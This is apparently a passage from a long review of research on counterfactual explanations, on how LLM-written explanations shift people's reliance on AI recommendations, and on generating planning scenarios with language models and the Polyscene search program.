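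Upadhyay and her co-authors consider the misaligned schedules more realistic, since no algorithm can know everything that matters to a person. But they designed those schedules to make the counterfactual's plan slow, and real circumstances may conflict with counterfactuals less often. The participants were also advising imaginary students rather than planning their own lives. A statistics course improved only statistics, so the experiments didn't test side effects like the applicant's moving loan.

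The researchers recommend that anyone who uses counterfactuals for recourse offer more than one. Lenders may resist, because each additional counterfactual reveals more of the rule. Someone who has seen both "income 45, debt 10" and "income 40, no debt", and knows that this lender's boundary is a straight line, can work out the whole rule, which requires an income of 40 plus another 5 for every 10 of debt. A lender may fear that applicants will use the rule to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

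### Giving the reader control of the search

The lender could let the applicant direct the search herself instead of offering her more counterfactuals. She could exclude moving house, for example, or mark her debt as hard to change. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested whether such control helps people understand a model. They gave 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe half an hour with a version of the search program DiCE.

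The students saw records with five numbers, labelled A to E, and a yes-or-no outcome, F. The labels had no meaning, so the students couldn't rely on general knowledge. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. Each click produced a table of ten counterfactuals. One group had no other controls. A second group had sliders that set how readily each feature could change, or excluded it. For a third group, the program moved the sliders at random. Afterwards, the students had to identify the features that mattered, predict the outcomes of new records, and choose the change most likely to reverse an outcome.

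| | No sliders | Random sliders | Own sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| "I understand how it works" (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those without them, but the differences in test scores were not statistically significant. The students with sliders also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood the algorithm less well. The researchers suspect that the group without sliders overestimated its understanding, since its test scores were no better.

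All three groups scored fairly well on a simple model, which left little room for sliders to help. Because every group saw counterfactuals, the study can't show how much anyone learned from the counterfactuals themselves.

The study also doesn't show whether control helps with recourse. The loan applicant would use a slider to enter something she knows about her own life, such as that she can't move, whereas the students knew nothing about feature B. GAM Coach, an earlier tool that Upadhyay and her co-authors describe, lets people enter such preferences. Its users preferred the personalised plans to standard ones, but the evaluation measured their opinions rather than whether the plans worked.

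Kölmel and colleagues suggest that a conversation might be less work than sliders. Their software had a chat function, but they didn't use it in the study. In principle, a language model could ask the applicant whether she would consider moving and how she would pay for it, then pass her answers to the search program. It would also have to work out how her plan would change her debt and run the lender's software on her full updated record. Otherwise it could write a sympathetic, personal letter whose advice would still result in a score of 37.

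### When the reader decides about someone else

The person who reads a counterfactual often isn't the person it describes. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) studied judges who use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment tool for defendants awaiting trial. It scores the risks of a new arrest and of a missed court date, based on the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. Local officials use a table to convert these scores into recommended release conditions, but the judge makes the final decision.

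The researchers interviewed eight sitting state judges, all from districts that used the tool. They gave the judges invented defendants based on real cases, along with the tool's recommendations, and asked them to think aloud. After each decision, they showed the judge which single changes to the defendant's record, such as one fewer conviction, would have altered the recommendation. The researchers found these counterfactuals with their own program, which tried every possible change, and did not use a language model to put them into words.

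At first, the judges mistook the counterfactuals for real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying they had to decide about the defendant in front of them. None of the counterfactuals changed a decision, even after the judges were explicitly coached on how to use them.

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may be the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's actions, but not what would have happened if the defendant had had a different past. Still, the counterfactuals were evidence about the tool. If one old conviction made the difference between "high risk" and "low risk", a judge could look into it and perhaps find that the crime was non-violent. If small changes moved the recommendation up and down, she could give it less weight. The judges did neither. Eight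 interviews can't show how common this reaction is, and officials without legal training may respond differently.

An official therefore needs a different counterfactual from the one that helps the person affected. It should point to a fact that could be recorded wrongly, whether or not the person could change it. "With one fewer conviction" is useless to a defendant, who can't undo a conviction, but it could give a judge a reason to check the court record. A loan officer reviewing the refused application could likewise use "with an income of 45" as a reason to check whether the applicant left out a second job. She needn't check the recorded debt, because even with no debt the score would be only 38.

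An auditor looks for patterns across many decisions, and the most informative changes may be impossible to make. Black law students could not act on the counterfactuals that changed their race to white, but those counterfactuals exposed the network's bias. An auditor of the risk score might similarly want to know how often a past felony conviction changes the recommendation. Yacoby and her co-authors note that such convictions fall disproportionately on non-white defendants.

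Ratings like those in CounterEval would steer a designer away from counterfactuals such as "Had you been a man, you would have been approved." It should score badly on feasibility, and it fails the definition of fairness that the raters received because it involves a sensitive feature. But if it is true, the lender's rule is unfair, not the explanation, and a woman who was refused could use it to contest the decision, though not to reapply. Search programs for recourse often forbid changes to features that people can't alter, which spares applicants impossible advice. An auditor looking for discrimination has to run the search again with those features free to change.

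## How written explanations change people's decisions

Suppose the lender's software recommends a decision and a loan officer makes the final one. When a language model adds a paragraph explaining each recommendation, the officer follows the software more often. The explanations have changed her decisions, but whether they have improved them depends on which additional recommendations she follows.

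*Reliance* is how often a person follows a system's recommendations. It is *appropriate* when the person follows right recommendations and rejects wrong ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe how people can fail at this by over-relying on a system and overlooking its errors, or by relying on themselves and ignoring its correct advice.

Say the software is right about 70 of every 100 applications. Here are the officer's decisions without an explanation, and with two imaginary kinds of explanation:

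| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 71 |
| Persuasive explanation | 63 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 72 |
| Informative explanation | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 84 |

With the persuasive explanation, she follows the software in 84 cases instead of 71 but makes only one more correct decision. With the informative explanation, she follows it in only 72 cases and gets 84 decisions right.

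In general, if a share $p$ of the advice is right, and she follows a share $a$ of the right advice and a share $b$ of the wrong advice, then for yes-or-no decisions

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Raising $a$ and $b$ by ten points each would give the lender seven more correct decisions per hundred and three more mistakes. Relying more on a mostly accurate system can therefore help a little, even if people do so uncritically. But telling them to trust the software more, without showing them any explanations, could have the same effect.

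Most experiments on this question use explanations that give reasons for a recommendation, not counterfactuals.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations of the same advice

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Half of them judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of the relevant facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Some got no explanation, while others read one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o's prediction was the same across the three styles. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

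Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it and raise reliance. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the order they expected. Only the neutral explanations raised it significantly above the level for the prediction alone. The increase for the persuasive style wasn't significant, and reliance seemed to drop back with the extreme style, perhaps because its exaggerated and manipulative language put people off.

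Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong. In every group, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But the explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. This pattern would explain why accuracy barely moved. GPT-4o was right in about 70% of cases, so if reliance had risen by five percentage points on both right and wrong predictions, people would have made about two more correct decisions per hundred, probably too few for an experiment of this size to detect.

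The share of participants who were more accurate than GPT-4o was 30% among those who saw only the prediction, 31% among those with neutral explanations, and 23 to 24% among those with either persuasive style. These differences weren't statistically significant. Explanations also didn't noticeably change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The extreme style slowed decisions, even though the timer started only when the whole explanation was on the screen.

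The immediate feedback gave these participants an unusually good chance to notice GPT-4o's mistakes. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The explanations also supported predictions that GPT-4o had actually made. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

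### Explanations of proposals and pictures

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a real selection process, in a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals for a competition on fair access to health care and decided whether each was good enough to go on to the next round. Some criteria were matters of fact, and others required personal judgement.

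Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons. Evaluators with help from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators were 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation if it came with reasons. The reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a failure on an objective criterion.

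One possible explanation is that evaluators can look up a factual claim in the proposal, but can't do the same when GPT-4 calls an idea unoriginal. Lane and colleagues' records of mouse clicks fit this explanation. Evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail a proposal on factual grounds overrode it more often, particularly when they had seen GPT-4's reasons. However, they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

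The effects were similar for experts and non-experts, but "expert" meant anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, with no medical knowledge required. Expertise mattered more in an experiment with skin images, whose participants were primary care physicians and people without clinical training. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes this experiment. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the value of the AI's help depended on who received it.

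Rejecting more proposals may be an improvement if many of them are poor. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the MIT Solve work, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators did better with GPT-4's recommendations than without them. Adding reasons to the recommendations made evaluators follow GPT-4 more often but did not further improve their performance. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals.

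Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a less favourable version: "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". The two versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, but in both, adding reasons didn't improve on the recommendations alone. The standard for a good decision was the opinion of an independent expert panel, which doesn't establish whether the proposals would have succeeded.

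Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, found a similar pattern with pictures of dogs. Participants identified breeds using an AI prediction and a heat map showing which parts of the picture had influenced it. In some cases, they also read an explanation by GPT-4o. The text raised their confidence, especially when the prediction was right, but it didn't improve their overall accuracy, and it made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. Because participants had the heat map either way, the experiment shows only the effect of adding text to a visual explanation.

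### Arguments for one side or both

A *one-sided* explanation argues only for the recommendation, while a *two-sided* one also argues against it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how both kinds affect whether people find an answer plausible. They took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is quiet and private, and its argument against was that people in many households share one.

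The researchers collected 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Raters saw the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. These are the averages:

| Arguments shown | Social, correct answer | Social, incorrect answer | General, correct answer | General, incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
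| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

GPT-4o's arguments changed people's ratings of answers even on questions they can usually answer without help. Arguments for incorrect answers made those answers seem more plausible, and arguments against correct answers lowered the correct answers' ratings by more than one point. GPT-4o had no new evidence about the situation, so its arguments could only draw attention to circumstances that might apply.

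Even arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may infer that it is only plausible. Differences between the earlier raters and the new ones could also have contributed. That objection doesn't apply to the difference between arguments for and against, because both sets of ratings came from the new raters.

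All the arguments narrowed the gap between ratings of correct and incorrect answers. On social questions, the gap fell from 1.77 points without any text to about 1. On general questions, it fell from 1.94 to 1.05 with arguments for the answer, 1.32 with arguments against it, and 1.46 with both, the smallest drop. However, raters scored single answers and never had to choose between a correct and an incorrect one.

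In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants decided whether to accept answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They had finished high school, and the problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes, so few could check the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

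There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a one-sided explanation, or a two-sided one. The one-sided and two-sided explanations came from another model, which wrote them after seeing the answer. These are the results, with the share of wrong answers accepted calculated from the other figures that Palod and colleagues report:

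| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |

The two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while the one-sided explanation led them to accept more of both. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and even people who saw the one-sided explanation were more accurate than those who saw no text.

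Palod and colleagues also measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that explanations increased it, but their figures show the opposite. False trust was highest, at 47%, for people who saw only the answer, and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. This share can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if they also accept many more right ones, as happened with the one-sided explanation.

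Each group made only about 200 judgments, so accuracy could easily differ by five points by chance. The two-sided explanation's 11-point advantage over the one-sided explanation on wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments per group and could also be due to chance. The best type of explanation may also depend on the reader. People who weren't confident they could solve a problem did best with two-sided explanations, while those more familiar with the problem seemed to get more help from the reasoning or its summary.

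None of these experiments compared a counterfactual with one-sided and two-sided text. A two-sided explanation of a loan refusal might cite the applicant's low income as a reason to refuse and her small debt as a reason to approve. It would not tell the loan officer that an income of 45 would have reversed the recommendation. The closest evidence on how people respond to counterfactuals comes from the earlier experiments on drink-driving predictions and internship advice, in which no language model wrote the explanations.

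### False reassurance when the data are wrong

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect judgments of a forecast. A program predicted a French household's electricity use for the next week from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the forecast and its SHAP table into prose. The same two models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments across five experiments. No people took part, so the results can suggest how an explanation might mislead a reader but don't show that it misleads people.

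| Reader's task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a changed input would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new week's error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
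| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows weren't statistically significant, and the uncertainty was large enough to allow for a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Readers had the input data and the SHAP table in both conditions, so an explanation that put the same numbers into words had little to add.

Lukassen and colleagues gave some readers a placebo, a fluent explanation of a different week's forecast, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation at all. These readers' average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for readers of the real explanation and 3.81 for those given no explanation. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical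 significance (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between the real and placebo texts doesn't prove that they had the same effect. In the first experiment, adding the real explanation didn't significantly raise the confidence of readers who already had the input data, the SHAP table and figures on the program's overall accuracy.

The clearest result is that readers recognised fewer unreliable forecasts when they had an explanation. The researchers altered the household's past consumption so that it was far too low in cold seasons and far too high in warm ones. They ran the forecasting program on the altered data and had the language models explain the new forecasts. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one.

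These explanations were written to follow the program's SHAP values, which matched the altered data. In winter, for example, an explanation might say that low consumption in recent weeks had lowered the forecast. That would correctly describe how the program reached its forecast, but it would make an implausible input sound like an ordinary reason. Lukassen and colleagues call this *false reassurance*, and it shows that an explanation faithful to the system can still make a reader's judgment worse.

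They suspect the effect would be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. But people and language models don't always respond to text in the same way. When Palta and colleagues gave their rating task to 17 language models, arguments for correct answers raised the models' average ratings, though the same arguments had lowered people's.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One remedy is two-sided text, which gives the reader information that a one-sided explanation leaves out. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read two-sided text accepted wrong answers least often, but they also accepted fewer right answers than with one-sided text. For the lender, the best choice would depend on how often the software is right and whether a bad loan costs more than turning down a good one.

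Stating the system's uncertainty has had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions with information about a classifier's uncertainty than with its prediction alone. Palod and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell which predictions were wrong among those with the same score. If the software is 70% confident about 100 applications, the officer can expect about 30 of the recommendations to be wrong but can't tell which ones.

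Palod and colleagues cite evidence that language models often overstate their confidence when they put it into words, particularly on specialised subjects, so a narrator shouldn't invent phrases such as "we are fairly sure". Lukassen and colleagues propose a separate warning, calculated from the data and shown before the explanation, when an input looks unlike those the system learned from. Such a warning might have flagged the altered electricity data, but they haven't tested it.

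Evidence on general disclaimers is harder to interpret because two papers summarise the same experiment differently. Marusich and colleagues report that persistent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance in a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson on reliance on language models. Palod and colleagues report that the remedies in that experiment reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. Both summaries could be partly right if people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. Showing sources may reduce reliance more selectively. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

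Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice. The loan officer could record her own decision before seeing the software's recommendation. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*, and Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI. None of the experiments above tested this approach with explanations written by a language model. Recording a decision first could also cause the opposite error, if the officer defends her decision against a correct recommendation.

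Organisations could also limit which kinds of decision they use AI for. In an interview in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux, who co-led the experiment on innovation proposals, suggests using AI for objective assessments so that people have more time for nuanced ones. This fits his finding that GPT-4's reasons swayed evaluators most on subjective criteria, but his experiment didn't test dividing the work this way.

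The simplest option is to show the loan officer the recommendation without the written explanation. Evaluators of innovation proposals made decisions at least as good with GPT-4's recommendation alone, and Marusich and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy without explanations. A refused applicant still needs a letter explaining what would have changed the decision, but the lender can send one without showing the officer a persuasive paragraph before the officer decides.

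## How language models produce sets of scenarios

Counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision a system has already made, while scenarios help an organisation prepare for a future it can't predict. The lender's planners might write one scenario in which defaults double and another in which people stop applying for loans, then work out how the company would cope with each.

### Shell's exercise and the criteria for scenarios

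Scenario planning became prominent at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's planners wrote several scenarios, ranging from one in which oil-producing states restricted supply to one in which growth continued without a crisis. The company's leaders had therefore already thought through such a disruption when an oil embargo came in 1973. This account relies on a 1985 article by Pierre Wack, one of the planners, so it is largely Shell's own version.

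Planners build scenarios around *drivers*, the uncertain factors that distinguish one future from another. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise. One driver is whether the cartel of oil producers stays united, and the other is whether war breaks out in the Middle East. Two drivers with two possible values each give four futures:

| | Peace | War |
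|---|---|---|
| United cartel | The future Shell expected | The United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel responds with an embargo |
| Divided cartel | The economy keeps growing | Left unexplored |

Shell's real scenarios focused on oil supply and the producers' revenues; Abdelwahed and colleagues added the war. Each extra driver with two possible values doubles the number of possible futures, so three drivers give eight and 15 give 32,768. Workshops therefore often keep only the two most uncertain drivers.

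Planners judge each scenario by four criteria and the whole set by a fifth. Here is how a scenario for the lender could fail each one:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It could happen, even if it is unlikely | Every borrower's income doubles overnight |
| Internally consistent | Its parts don't contradict each other | Interest rates fall all year, and borrowers default because their rates have risen |
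| Relevant | It bears on the decision at hand | A foreign election that affects neither the lender nor its borrowers |
| Challenging | It contests what the organisation expects | Everything goes as the budget assumes |
| Differentiated (the set) | The scenarios differ in structure | Defaults rise by 50%, 60% and 70%, each time for the same reason |

### Drafting from a prompt

Many foresight professionals already use AI to develop scenarios. For the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the forum and the OECD surveyed 167 experts from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to scenario development, or roughly four in ten of all the experts surveyed. Among AI users, 69% also used it for trend analysis and 60% for scanning for early signs of change.

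Most users used AI only for simpler research tasks, such as summarising information. More advanced users had it suggest scenarios from documents they uploaded, and very few used it throughout their process. When users described the benefits, 39% mentioned saving time and only 10% mentioned scenario development. The survey covered AI in general, but the most common tools were language-model products such as Copilot and ChatGPT. The experts came from three professional networks, so they may not represent the whole field.

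*Instant Scenarios*, from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), describes how two people there drafted scenarios by giving a language model seven prompts. They needed material for strategy meetings and had minutes for work that normally takes weeks. They first described their organisation, the people and institutions it dealt with, and wider factors such as elections. Then they asked the model to list the organisation's objectives and the changes that could disrupt them, and to combine these into "four contrasting, coherent story-scenarios". Finally, the model wrote questions for the organisation to consider and put everything into a table.

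The only safeguards for consistency here are the word "coherent" in the prompt and the people who read the drafts. OPSI advises users to correct each response before sending the next prompt and to check for invented facts and biases. It says the results may be good enough for informal internal discussions but need thorough review before official publication.

Users prompt the model to choose which changes matter most and how they fit together, as well as to write the scenarios, even though OPSI summarizes the method as "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". Unless users add their own research, the scenarios depend on the changes the model suggests. Users also lose the discussion they would have had while writing the scenarios themselves, which OPSI considers valuable in its own right. OPSI doesn't report whether the scenarios improved the meetings.

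In a more elaborate approach, a model plays a panel of experts. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, and an organiser uses their combined answers to write the next questionnaire. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a version in which GPT-4o-mini played the organiser and all the experts. The experts differed only in the nationality, education and experience assigned in their instructions. The researchers ran the study 12 times, with 5 or 15 experts discussing the future of generative AI over five rounds.

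Geopolitical tensions and collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic disparities in 11, and sustainability in only three. The simulated experts were mostly positive about AI and mentioned its risks only in passing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the recurring themes came from their opening questions or from the model. The model's knowledge was 15 months out of date, which matters for a subject that changes so fast. There was no human panel for comparison, so it is unclear whether the simulated experts missed anything real ones would have raised.

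The panel produced themes and proposals, so someone would still have to turn them into separate scenarios. For example, one run suggested both decentralised rules for AI and a single global framework, which would be hard to fit into one scenario but could be the basis of two contrasting ones. The software removed questions that were too similar, but the researchers describe no step that checked the answers for contradictions.

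### Why drafts by a language model may be too similar

A set of scenarios is of little use if they all tell much the same story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories by ten language models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum in response to the same 44 prompts. Annotators read a reference story and two others written from the same prompt, then decided which of the two was closer to the reference in narrative.

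Annotators judged a model's story to be closer to the reference story than a person's 91% of the time when another model had written the reference, and 73% of the time when another person had, although the second figure comes from only 11 comparisons. D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models write a kind of average story. It resembles many individual human stories, but the models' stories vary less than human ones do.

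To compare all ten models, the researchers had GPT-5 extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then computed how similar the stories were on these features. This method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. When one of the two candidate stories had the same type of author as the reference story, the method chose it as the more similar one in 31% of cases when the author was a person, but in about 80 to 90% of cases for most of the larger models.

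The usual remedies did little to make the stories more varied. The researchers showed the models all the earlier stories by models in their group and asked for one as different from those as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but the models' stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones. The researchers also raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but only for three versions of a small model, OLMo. This noticeably increased variety in just one of them. The researchers assessed the results of both experiments with a program that had agreed with people in 77% of cases.

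The stories were amateur fiction, so applying the findings to scenarios is an inference. Still, a planner who asks for four "contrasting" scenarios is giving much the same kind of instruction that failed to make the stories diverse. The planner should therefore check that the scenarios have different causes and consequences, because scenarios with different titles can have the same plot.

### Letting people choose the drivers

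People can make the scenarios differ by choosing the drivers themselves and leaving only the writing to the model. Suppose the lender's planners choose interest rates and unemployment, each of which can be high or low. They give the model one combination at a time, such as high interest rates with low unemployment, and ask how the economy could get there from today. The planners have fixed the four endings in advance, so the endings will differ if the model follows its instructions.

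The planners can also check whether each combination makes sense before the model writes anything. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe cross-impact balance analysis, in which analysts judge how the drivers influence one another. A program then tests every combination and keeps only those that fit these judgments. If the planners added defaults as a driver and judged that high unemployment pushes them up, the program would reject any combination with high unemployment and few defaults, unless another driver pushed defaults down at least as strongly.

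This check covers only the end state, so the model can still contradict itself in the events leading up to it. For example, it might have the central bank raise interest rates to fight inflation after a year of falling prices. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found that language models told incoherent stories. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the method doesn't prevent them.

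Choosing the drivers in advance also excludes futures that depend on anything else. If nobody thinks of a cyberattack, scenarios built from interest rates and unemployment will not include one. Experts tend to favour familiar futures and stay close to their initial assumptions, and Abdelwahed and colleagues note that the evidence on whether scenario planning corrects these biases is mixed. Some of the experts in the World Economic Forum's survey used AI to look for blind spots in their own thinking. But respondents also complained that AI draws on existing knowledge and struggles to be forward-looking, so it may share some of those blind spots.

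### Computing which futures can happen

Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, Polyscene, generates scenarios without a language model. An analyst lists the possible events, the conditions each one requires and the changes it causes. In the Shell example, the United States can resupply Israel only after war breaks out, and the cartel can impose an embargo only after the resupply. The analyst also specifies what the organisation cares about, what it expects and the largest number of events a scenario may contain, called the *budget*.

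The program searches every sequence of events within the budget and rejects those that fail the criteria. It treats a scenario as plausible if every action serves the interests of whoever takes it, responds to another action or prepares for one that does either, and if the events form one connected story. Here are some sequences from the Shell example, in which the organisation cares about how well the United States can afford oil:

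| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| War, resupply, embargo | Accepted |
| Cartel splits, economy grows | Accepted |
| War, resupply | Irrelevant, because the United States can afford as much oil as before |
| War, cartel splits, economy grows | Implausible, because the war leads to nothing |
| War, resupply, embargo, cartel splits | Inconsistent, because a divided cartel can't maintain an embargo |

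Polyscene returns only one scenario for each combination of final driver values, so that the scenarios differ from one another. With a limit of three events, the Shell rules allow 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens, and Polyscene accepts only two. It rules out a united cartel at peace because Shell expected that future, and it can't reach a divided cartel at war because that takes at least four events.

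Unlike a prompt, this search guarantees that every scenario follows the analyst's rules at every step. It also doesn't rank scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures. But it can't show whether the rules are right, and it can never include an event that the analyst left out. The output is only a list of events. A language model could turn the list into a story, but someone would then have to check it for the kinds of errors models make when they put counterfactuals into words.

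### Polyscene's wars and shipping crises

Abdelwahed and colleagues used Polyscene to generate possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, and the budget was five events. Polyscene returned eight scenarios. Five of them ended with a single war:

| War | Polyscene's story | What happened by January 2026 |
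|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia makes demands, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia, and Russia masses forces and attacks | Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 |
| Iran and Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes Iran | They exchanged strikes in 2024 and fought again in June 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Iran masses forces and strikes the United States | The United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran fired missiles at an American base |
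| Iran and Ukraine | Iran masses forces and strikes Ukraine, then masses forces against the United States | No war |
| Russia and the United States | Russia imposes sanctions, the United States appeals to Iran for support, Russia threatens the United States, and the United States masses forces and strikes | No war |

The other three scenarios combined two of these wars. All three pairs that actually fought were among the five at war in Polyscene's scenarios. Five pairs chosen at random from the 15 would include all three only about 2% of the time.

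Most of this success probably comes from the starting data. All five pairs were among the seven already classed as hostile or tense in the researchers' data. Five pairs picked at random from those seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened and present the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

The stories are less convincing than their endings. Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, although the same data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine and as a trading partner of Russia. The rules allow this, but a planner would probably find it hard to believe. The scenarios also did not include the overlap between Russia's war with Ukraine and Iran's conflicts with Israel and the United States, but when allowed up to seven events, Polyscene found a future in which Russia was fighting Ukraine while Iran was fighting the United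 States.

Abdelwahed and colleagues made many choices that affected these results. They defined 65 types of action based on a standard classification of political events, and supplied tables of alliances, borders and sanctions. They classed two countries as at war at the start if news data recorded each side using force against the other at least 280 times in a week. When checking the results, they used a looser definition that counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war.

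They also took the position of a European manufacturer whose parts come from Asia through the Suez Canal. The drivers were whether the canal was closed, whether container ships took another route, and whether the manufacturer stopped a production line. From the same date and with the same budget, Polyscene found three futures but missed a fourth that came true:

| Canal closed | Ships diverted | Production stopped | Found by Polyscene | What happened |
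|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Container ships avoided the Red Sea after attacks that began in late 2023 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Did not occur |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 |

The researchers don't count the *Ever Given* as a success, because they had used that event to set the threshold for a closed canal. For the Red Sea diversion, Polyscene got the outcome right but the cause wrong. In its story, ships take another route because something blocks the canal, which the authorities later clear, but the real ships were avoiding attacks.

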